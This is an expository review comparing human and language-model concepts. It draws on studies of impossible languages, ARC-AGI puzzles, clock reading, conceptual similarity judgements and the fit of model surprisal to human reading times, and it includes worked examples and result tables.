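Text is the fairest basis for comparing people with language models, since people write it for each other. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task models are trained to do, predicting how a passage from the web continues. People did worse than even relatively small models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3, both at naming the next word and at judging how likely the candidate words were.

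This gap has almost certainly widened since, because larger models predict text better and people haven't changed. But it is poor evidence that models have concepts foreign to people. People don't practise guessing the next word, and much of the skill is knowing thousands of small facts about frequency, such as how often "here" follows "click" on web pages, so a model can outperform people by knowing familiar things in more detail.

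### Impossible languages

Artificial languages allow a more controlled test because researchers can choose the rule to be learned. In a 2023 newspaper essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages a child can learn. If models lack that limit, languages that are impossible for humans should be machine-native.

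In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by systematically altering English. The table applies their main transformations to the sentence "She paints the old wooden fence every summer", treating each word as one unit. The experiments instead used tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Transformation | Rule | Result |
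|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | every the fence She summer wooden paints old |
| Deterministic shuffle | One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | old summer She fence paints every wooden the |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every second word, then the words left out | She the wooden every paints old fence summer |
| Partial reverse | Everything after a marker R runs backwards | She paints the R summer every fence wooden old |
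| Full reverse | The whole sentence runs backwards (marker omitted here) | summer every fence wooden old the paints She |
| Hop | The verb's ending becomes a marker S, four words later | She paint the old wooden fence S every summer |

Kallini and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 117 million parameters, from scratch on each language. They measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each of the three classes of language (shuffled, reversed and hop) had one control. The control for hop put the marker directly after the verb.

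English was easiest throughout training. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the deterministic shuffles. The reversed languages were much closer in difficulty to their control, and the hop languages were barely harder than theirs. In the hop languages, GPT-2 learned to predict the marker four words late, though with less confidence than in the control. Internally, it handled the rule in much the same way, tracking whether the subject was singular or plural and passing that information to the position where the marker was due. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2, like people, is biased toward languages in which related words are close together.

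Critics reply that the hardest languages are a poor test of Chomsky's claim. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, note that a random shuffle has no word order to learn, and that a deterministic shuffle is really a different scrambled language for each sentence length. Any learner should find several scrambled languages harder than one. They consider it more revealing that GPT-2 learned the simpler impossible languages almost as easily as English. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the control doesn't isolate the kind of rule that people are supposed to prefer. Linguists think that human grammar works on phrases instead of counted positions, but a marker directly after the verb fits either kind of rule.

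Results from other languages are mixed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. In every language except Italian, the real version had the lowest average perplexity at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. The paper explains that deterministic shuffles are hard because the word order depends on sentence length, which a model that processes text from left to right doesn't have in advance.

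Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested nine languages with a broader mix of transformations. GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version of a language as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Like Yang and colleagues, they found that GPT-2 doesn't separate real languages as a class from impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder to learn than English shuffled in groups of three.

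The design of the network matters too. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports single training runs in which GPT-2 did clearly better on natural English than on altered versions, but LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed little difference. Reversed text was the hardest condition for their GPT-2, although it had been one of the easier ones in experiments by Kallini and colleagues.

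### How people do on impossible languages

Establishing a gap between people and models also requires evidence about people. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticises Kallini and colleagues for having no human comparison, and for ranking languages as more or less impossible without a theory of what makes a language impossible. The claim that people cannot learn impossible languages rests mainly on linguistic theory and a few brain-imaging experiments. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites such experiments as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones.

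*Syntax Acquisition in Healthy Adults and Post-Stroke Individuals* (Kirsch, Elser et al., 2022) reviews earlier findings that healthy adults can learn "impossible" artificial rules, meaning rules that break universal grammar, although a language savant, a person with an exceptional gift for languages, could not. In the paper's own experiment, 37 healthy adults and 49 stroke patients classified sequences of meaningless syllables. They were most accurate on sequences that followed universal grammar, but they got better at the others with training. An adult can presumably work out a hop rule as a puzzle, but universal grammar is supposed to prevent a child from picking it up as part of a native language.

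People and models don't always differ in which artificial grammars they find easier to learn. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested both on two grammars, A and B, and both learned A better. Two grammars are too few, though, to show whether people and models generally find the same rules hard.

### Impossible languages in larger models

GPT-2 was already old when Kallini and colleagues used it, so the question is whether larger models behave differently. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained GPT-2 and much larger models on the same kinds of altered English. They report how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on its English control:

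| Transformation | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Deterministic shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Partial reverse | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Hop, counting words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

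(B stands for billions of parameters.)

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. For a deterministic shuffle, the extra perplexity falls from 58 per cent in GPT-2 to 37 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 17 per cent in the largest Qwen. A random shuffle also adds less perplexity in the Qwen models than in GPT-2, but within each family it adds more in the largest model than in the smallest, rising from 88 to 92 per cent between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models and from 34 to 39 per cent between the smallest and largest Qwen. Larger models get better at ordinary English, but a random shuffle has no word order for them to learn.

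If the conclusion is right, the gap between people and models is growing, because scrambled English is becoming nearly as easy for models as ordinary English while remaining much harder for people. The set of machine-native languages would then have expanded. But Jia and colleagues tested no people, so the comparison lacks human data.

The evidence that size is responsible is also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The Qwen models provide the cleanest test, because Jia and colleagues list the same 18 trillion words and word fragments of training text for every size. Among these models, the extra perplexity on the deterministic shuffle stayed at about 22 per cent as the number of parameters rose fourteenfold, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion. It fell only in the 14-billion model, so the trend with size depends on a single model. The smallest Qwen also had a smaller gap than a Llama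 model six times its size. That difference must come from something other than the number of parameters, perhaps the training text or the way each family splits words into fragments.

The comparison between models also depends on the measure, because a percentage increase in perplexity is not the same as a percentage increase in surprisal, and the models start from very different levels on ordinary English. GPT-2's perplexity of 23.24 corresponds to 4.54 bits per token, and the deterministic shuffle added 0.66 bits, or 15 per cent. The largest Qwen's perplexity of 2.47 corresponds to 1.30 bits, and the shuffle added 0.23 bits, or 17 per cent. The shuffle therefore added about two thirds fewer bits for the largest Qwen than for GPT-2, but the increase was no smaller as a share of surprisal on ordinary English.

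Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the billion-parameter models, giving further training to models already pretrained on trillions of words. Such a model has already learned English and may only need to learn how to unscramble it, whereas a child or an untrained network would have to learn the vocabulary, the grammar and the strange word order together. Fine-tuning therefore shows how readily a model trained on English adapts to a code, rather than how easily the coded language can be learned from scratch.

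Jia and colleagues attribute their results to a shift from grammar to meaning. They disabled parts of each network and found that damage to the later layers, which they associate with meaning, usually did more harm. However, the 14-billion-parameter model, which improved most clearly, showed the opposite pattern. A better test of scale would be to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same altered text and teach the same languages to people.

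### Visual puzzles and games

The best-known tests that favour people are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires almost no knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, number and shape.

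For years language models did very badly on the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024) measured average human scores of 76 per cent on the easier public puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder ones. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on a separate set of puzzles, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. The improvement over GPT-4o came mostly from new training methods and extra computation during answering, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

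The organisers responded with harder versions. In the second, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each puzzle had been solved by at least two people and the average test-taker scored about 60 per cent, while the best models scored in the low single digits. Eleven months later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent, closing a gap that had looked like a basic difference in reasoning.

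ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch. Models are scored on how many moves they need compared with people, so a model that finishes a game in far more moves gets little credit. The models tested in March were several releases old by December 2026, and after what happened to ARC-AGI-2, their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

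High scores on these puzzles don't show that models now solve them with human concepts. A model can produce the right grid from a rule that happens to fit the examples, such as one about the colour codes of individual cells, where a person would see a falling object. When models were failing, the cause may have been trouble reading the grids or keeping track of long calculations, rather than a lack of concepts like "inside" or "symmetrical". Asking a model for its rule and testing that rule on new grids comes closer to testing its concepts than scoring its answers does.

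### Clocks and simple shapes

Tests of simple perception show a similar gap, though its cause is more obvious. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024) asked four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. People find these trivial, but the models averaged about 58 per cent accuracy.

Reading a clock has proved harder still for models. On ClockBench, a set of pictures of analogue clocks that the developer Alek Safar published in September 2025, people read the time correctly 89 per cent of the time, while the best of 11 models managed 13 per cent. The following spring, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50 per cent, much closer to the human score but still below it.

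When a model read a clock correctly in ClockBench, it could usually answer follow-up questions too, such as what the time would be in another time zone or after adding a few hours. This suggests that the models had a working concept of clock time and that their difficulty was in reading the position of the hands.

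## Comparisons of model concepts with human judgements

Psychologists study how people relate concepts by asking them, for example, which of three objects is the odd one out, how strongly a word is connected with smell, or whether a robin or a penguin is a better example of a bird. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, or infer its answers from its internal representations, and correlate the results with people's. The correlation measures how similarly the model and people relate concepts to one another, which a test score does not.

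### Representational similarity analysis

People and models describe concepts in different units, so researchers often compare the distances between concepts instead of the concepts themselves, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the words "pasta", "noodles" and "roses". Pasta and roses may both score high for smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles because of its taste and appearance.

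In an invented example, people rate the smell and taste of pasta as 2 and 5, noodles as 2 and 4, and roses as 5 and 1. A model rates pasta as 3 and 4, noodles as 1 and 4, and roses as 3 and 1. The distance between two words is the square root of the summed squared differences in their ratings. For people, the distance between pasta and roses is √((2 − 5)² + (5 − 1)²) = 5.

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance for the model |
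|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Noodles and roses | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Pasta and noodles are the closest pair in both the model's ranking and the human one, but the other two pairs are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order, is 1 − 6(0² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Real studies use far more words, and 1,000 words make 499,500 pairs.

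The score depends heavily on the formula used to compare the two lists of distances. Cosine similarity, another such formula, gives 0.95 for the same table, because distances are never negative and any two lists of them therefore look somewhat alike. People also disagree with each other, so a model's score means little without a human ceiling, which researchers usually estimate with a measure such as the correlation between one half of the raters and the other.

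### Categories and typical examples

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic 1970s experiments, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The researchers took each model's embedding of every item, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into tight clusters, to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories.

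The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and 0.55 with those from their best layer. But the embeddings only weakly reflected how typical people find each item. People rate a robin as a typical bird and a bat as a very poor example of one, so the embedding of "robin" should be closer than that of "bat" to the embedding of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

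Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score any grouping by

L = complexity + β × distortion

where β sets the weight of the second term, and they use β = 1. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals log₂N − (1/N) Σ nᵢ log₂nᵢ. Eight animals in one group give 0 bits, two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Large groups are simple but lump together things that differ, while small groups do the reverse. A low L means a good balance.

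The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning. However, part of this result follows from the method. K-means forms clusters by reducing distortion, which is not why people form categories, so its clusters would tend to have a lower L even if the embeddings captured human similarity perfectly.

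The weak result for typicality may also be due more to the embeddings than to the models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the internal representation from which the model produced "moon". They mainly used Llama 3 70B without any post-training.

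These representations placed 91 per cent of objects in the right human category. They also captured differences within categories. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. Speed is different from typicality, but the result shows that a model can hold finely graded information that a comparison of single-word embeddings may miss.

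The same representations matched human judgements less well when people had judged pictures. The representations gave the same odd one out of three objects as people did in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a human ceiling of 68 per cent. Errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture.

### Senses, movement and emotion

People learn colour and texture by looking and touching, so H−M, the set of concepts only people have, may be largest where concepts depend on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this with about 4,442 words that people had rated in two earlier projects. Seven of the rated dimensions, such as emotional arousal, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six were sensory and five were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the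 same words.

The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other, and counted a model as passing if they found no sign of this. Models passed in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-bodily dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 on the sensory dimensions and 2 of 20 on the movement dimensions. GPT-4 did best, passing on all seven non-bodily dimensions, four sensory dimensions and two movement dimensions. GPT-3.5 passed on four non-bodily dimensions and no sensory or movement ones.

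The models trained on images as well as text were closer to human judgements on visual dimensions, though later studies found no general benefit from training on images. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than image training, so comparing the two can't show which change helped.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had twenty Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but the biggest differences between models and people concerned animacy, emotion and social content. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Xu, Peng and colleagues, who found models closest to people on non-bodily dimensions, including emotional ones. The two studies used different languages and definitions, and Hong and colleagues also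 used brain recordings in their comparison.

### What comes to mind for abstract words

Rating a word for emotion is easier than thinking of emotion unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on both. In the first experiment, each model listed four things it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, social situations, inner states such as feelings, and verbal associations.

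People named inner states in 32.5 per cent of their answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13.5 per cent. Verbal associations made up 26 per cent of people's answers and 45 to 48 per cent of the two models' answers. For each of the four kinds of answer, the researchers correlated the model's share with people's share across the 293 words, then averaged the correlations. The best model averaged 0.38, compared with a human ceiling of 0.97.

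A second experiment asked for five clues to each of 235 other abstract words and gave almost the same result. The best model reached 0.37, and the ceiling was 0.92. On concrete words from the same experiment, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53.

The gap remained after several changes to the first experiment. Chlapanis and colleagues asked three leading models for 12 answers instead of four, and separately told them to write what an ordinary person would think of first. The best score in either case was about 0.35. Telling the models to recall personal experiences made their answers less like people's. The researchers had used another language model to sort the answers, but sorting a sample by hand barely changed the scores.

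When the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time, the best score was 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87. The two tasks also gave different answers about size:

| Model | Parameters | Listing what comes to mind | Rating on named dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.20 | 0.71 |
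| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Human ceiling | – | 0.97 | 0.87 |

In the Gemma and Llama families, the larger models were much better at rating. Most of that improvement came from the sensory dimensions, where Gemma's score rose from −0.09 to 0.70. Performance at listing showed no steady trend with size, and the largest Gemma and GPT-OSS models did worse than smaller models in the same families. Larger models therefore seem to contain more information about how people connect words with the senses, but not to use it as people do when they answer freely.

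### Similarity to people as models grow

The most optimistic finding about size, and one of the oldest, is that larger models generally match Wikidata better than smaller models in the same family. Wikidata is a large database of facts about people, places and things. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared 21 models from four families with it. The researchers represented both the models' words and the database's entries as points, then rotated and rescaled one set to fit the other. For 4,000 words left out of the fitting, they checked whether the right entry was among the 50 nearest. The best model succeeded for more than 60 per cent of the words, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing.

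Although Wikidata is a human product, it doesn't record how people judge similarity. Most of the models were also small by current standards, with 4 million to 7 billion parameters, so the growth that Christiansen and colleagues saw could level off in larger models.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found such a levelling-off in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*. They used three Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so size was the main difference between them. For each concept, they collected 400 sentences that mentioned it and 1,000 about other concepts. A neuron, a single unit in the network, counted as an "expert" on cats if its activity alone distinguished the sentences about cats from the others well enough.

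The researchers measured the similarity of two concepts by how many experts they shared. If "cat" and "dog" had 200 experts each and 100 in common, their similarity would be 100 out of 300, or 0.33. Across 1,000 pairs of words, the correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with 1 billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. The human ceiling was 0.84.

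This plateau above 1 billion parameters may not reflect a real limit. A score of 0.79 is so close to the ceiling that further improvement would be hard to detect. The result also depends on how good a neuron has to be to count as an expert. With a stricter standard, larger models matched human judgements more closely than smaller ones, because the smaller ones had so few experts that many pairs of concepts shared none.

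Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of model size from the effects of other design choices. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third, and compared the results with judgements from 12,340 people. A model's number of parameters had a correlation of 0.45 with how closely it matched people, but no significant effect once the researchers controlled for other design choices. The strongest predictor was post-training to follow instructions.

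However, some of those other choices are closely tied to size. Models with wider layers were more like people, and large models usually have wider layers, so part of the effect attributed to width may be due to size. Greater capability didn't guarantee similarity either, since some weaker open models were more like people than GPT-5.4 was.

| Study | What it compared with human data | Effect of size |
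|---|---|---|
| Christiansen and colleagues | Embeddings, with a database | Similarity mostly rose in all four families |
| Shani and colleagues | Clusters of embeddings, with categories | A model with 340 million parameters matched or beat some 100 times larger |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Shared neurons, with similarity ratings | Similarity rose, then levelled off above 1 billion parameters |
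| Studdiford and colleagues | Choices among three objects | Similarity rose, but not after allowing for other design choices |
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings on ten dimensions | Similarity rose unevenly |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Ratings on 14 dimensions | Similarity rose, mostly on sensory dimensions |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Free lists for abstract words | No steady trend |

### Why the measures disagree

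All these studies assume that a model has a single arrangement of concepts. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested that assumption with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They worked out the arrangement of the 30 concepts separately from lists of features, choices among three items, and ratings of pairs. People's three arrangements agreed well, each accounting for 72 to 96 per cent of the variation in another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans.

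GPT-3's three arrangements agreed much less with one another. Its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half of the variation in the arrangements from its own feature lists and choices. GPT-3 is old, but the 2026 results also differed between rating and listing, which shows that results for recent models still depend a great deal on the task. A single figure for how human a model's concepts are may therefore have no clear meaning.

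The measured match between a model's concepts and human judgements also depends on which part of the model researchers examine. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used embeddings from the last layer of the same Pythia models, the correlation with people was never above 0.25, compared with 0.79 for neurons. One likely reason is that they took the embeddings from single words, and a word such as "apple" can mean a fruit or a company, whereas the sentences used to find expert neurons make the meaning clear. The model also uses the last layer to predict the next word, so the embeddings may reflect what tends to follow "apple" as well as what an apple is.

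Prompted answers, by contrast, can exaggerate the effect of model size. A small model may have a concept but misunderstand the rating scale, and a larger one will then score better just by following the instructions. The human ratings are also public, so larger models may remember more of them from training. Neither problem explains the flat results for free lists, which came from models that could follow the instructions.

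Post-training also affects the measures differently. Studdiford and colleagues found that it made models more like people in choices among three objects. In free lists, it seemed to make them less like people. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before post-training and 0.36 after it. However, Chlapanis and colleagues could make this comparison for only two models, and the extra examples that models without post-training needed in the prompt may have influenced their answers. Part of the difference between the measures may also arise because models that follow instructions well have an advantage when choosing one of two named objects.

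The results suggest that even small models learn much of how people group everyday objects, and that larger models learn more about the senses. They don't show the gap steadily widening with size on any of these measures. The clearest remaining difference is in what models generate unprompted about abstract words, and increasing model size hasn't reliably reduced it.

### Concepts without a human word

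These comparisons all start from words or categories that people already use. They can therefore show that a model lacks a human concept (H−M) or has a distorted version of it, but they can't detect concepts that only the model has (M−H). A model that matched people perfectly on 4,442 words and also had 1,000 concepts of its own could get the same score as a model that matched them perfectly and had none.

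Models differ from people in similar ways. In the experiments on abstract words, their answers were closer to each other's than to people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that different models also agreed more about 15 emotions than random groups of people did. This agreement might hint at concepts that the models share with each other, but they also learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training, which could produce it without any new concept.

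Open-ended questions allow more surprising answers than ratings do. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) asked people and models to complete analogies such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to...". The models' most common answer was "innocence", which no person gave, and raters preferred many of the answers that only models had produced. But innocence is an ordinary human concept, even if its use here was unexpected. To find a concept that people lack, researchers would have to start with patterns inside the model, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and then check whether people already have words for them.

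## Comparisons with reading times and brain recordings

People read predictable words faster than unexpected ones, so the time a reader spends on each word roughly indicates how much they expected it. Researchers can compare these times with the probabilities a language model gives the same words, without asking the model for ratings or relying on it to follow instructions. In English, larger models' probabilities match reading times less well than smaller models' do, which is the clearest published evidence that the gap widens with size.

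### Surprisal and reading time

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave the word, based on the words before it:

S(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points, which found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Suppose a small model gives a rare surname in a news story a probability of 1/1,000 (about 10 bits) and a large model gives it 1/10 (about 3.3 bits). If each bit added 4 milliseconds of reading time (an invented figure), the small model would predict a slowdown of about 40 milliseconds at the surname and the large model about 13.

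In practice, researchers estimate the number of milliseconds per bit with a regression. A simple version is:

reading time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + b₃ × surprisal

Length is the number of letters in the word, and position is its place in the sentence. Many studies also include the word's frequency and the properties of the words just before it, because a hard word often slows people down on the next one. Researchers fit the regression with and without surprisal and compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each fit makes the observed reading times. The gain from adding surprisal shows how much the language model's expectations help predict human reading.

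A large model's lower surprisal worsens the fit when it falls proportionally much more for some words than for others. If the model halved the surprisal of every word, b₃ would double and the predicted reading times would stay the same. But suppose readers slow down by 40 milliseconds at the surname and by 8 at a common word, and both models give the common word a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits of surprisal. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the small model predicts both slowdowns correctly. For the large model, the best compromise (by least squares, ignoring the other terms) is about 9.9 milliseconds per bit. That predicts 33 milliseconds for the surname, which is too short, and 20 for the common word, which is far too long.

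### Larger models and English readers

Language models that predicted text better once seemed to predict human reading times better too. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* reported this in 2020 after comparing more than two dozen models, most of them small by later standards.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. They compared surprisal from four GPT-2 models, five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against two sets of reading times. One came from 181 people who pressed a button to reveal each word of ten stories, and the other from eye-tracking of 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every model family and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit got worse with each step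 up in size.

The errors followed the pattern in the surname example. Regressions based on larger models underestimated how long people spent reading nouns and adjectives, especially names, and overestimated it for some function words, such as conjunctions.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, attributed the poorer fit of larger models to rare words. They divided the words in four sets of reading data into five groups by frequency, and the fit declined most steeply with model size in the rarest group. They also examined Pythia models at several points in training. For roughly the first 2 billion tokens, size made little difference to surprisal, and learning to predict rare words improved the fit. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words while the smaller ones improved more slowly, and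 the fit to human reading got worse.

### Why large models predict rare words too well

Larger models fit reading times worse even when they have not seen the test passages in training, though memorising the passages can exaggerate the effect. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) searched two collections of training text for passages from five reading datasets and found few long matches. They then trained three small models, with 28 million to 162 million parameters, on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five datasets. Training the models on the test passages made the trend steeper.

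Training on too much text may also worsen models' fit to human reading times. The fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens, which would already take a person decades to read, but Pythia's training continued to 300 billion. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text and the larger ones still ended up further from human readers. Size also matters because it lets a model learn more from each example.

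A third explanation is that models retain the preceding text too well. People quickly forget the exact wording of a passage, while a model can use any word still within its context. In their 2024 study, Oh and colleagues cut the context of the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The surprisal of rare words rose more in the larger models, so those models had relied more on distant text. However, the larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words, so a shorter memory would remove only part of their advantage.

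Limiting a model's memory sometimes improves its fit to human reading times. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) cites several studies in which a shorter context, a smaller memory or a bias towards recent words had this effect.

But limiting memory does not reliably restore the fit, and how researchers limit it seems to matter. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained models with and without a memory that fades as human memory does, using about as much text as a child might encounter. The fading memory helped the models learn language, including grammar, but made their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times. None of the existing explanations for why better models fit worse could account for this result.

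### Simple word statistics

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics about neighbouring words. The simplest one that uses context is bigram probability, the chance of a word given only the word before it. For example, "York" has a high bigram probability after "New".

The researchers tested the idea with three families of models, each saved at many points in training. For every saved copy, they measured how closely its surprisal followed bigram surprisal, which depends only on the preceding word, and how closely it followed the time people spent on a word before first moving on. Copies that followed bigram surprisal more closely also followed reading times more closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the two measures across the three families and two sets of eye-tracking data.

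The timing of eye movements makes this plausible. On average, a reader's eyes leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and planning the movement takes more than 100 of those. So readers must often start the movement before they have fully worked out how the preceding words fit together. If so, reading times reflect quick, shallow expectations, and a large model could match the fuller understanding that readers reach more slowly but still predict their reading times poorly.

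### The test on Chinese

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern also holds in Mandarin Chinese. They trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and compared them with eye-tracking data from three kinds of text. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but they are comparable only within a row because the datasets differ in size.

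| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The pattern from English only partly holds. Larger models fitted the encyclopaedia-style passages much worse but the novel better. On the news reports, a medium-sized model fitted total reading time best, but the score for the first glance at each word fell steadily from 135 for the smallest model to 78 for the largest.

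The Chinese results also limit how much simple word statistics can explain. As training went on, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by 24 per cent on the news reports and only 3 per cent on the novel. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre might matter, but they had only one work of fiction. Genre alone is an unlikely explanation, because in English the fit also got worse as models grew for people reading an Agatha Christie detective novel.

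### Human-like expectations in the inner layers

All these comparisons use the model's final prediction. Researchers can also estimate what it would predict at an earlier layer by applying its output step directly to that layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. In one set of story-reading data, surprisal from layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the models improved the fit more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth.

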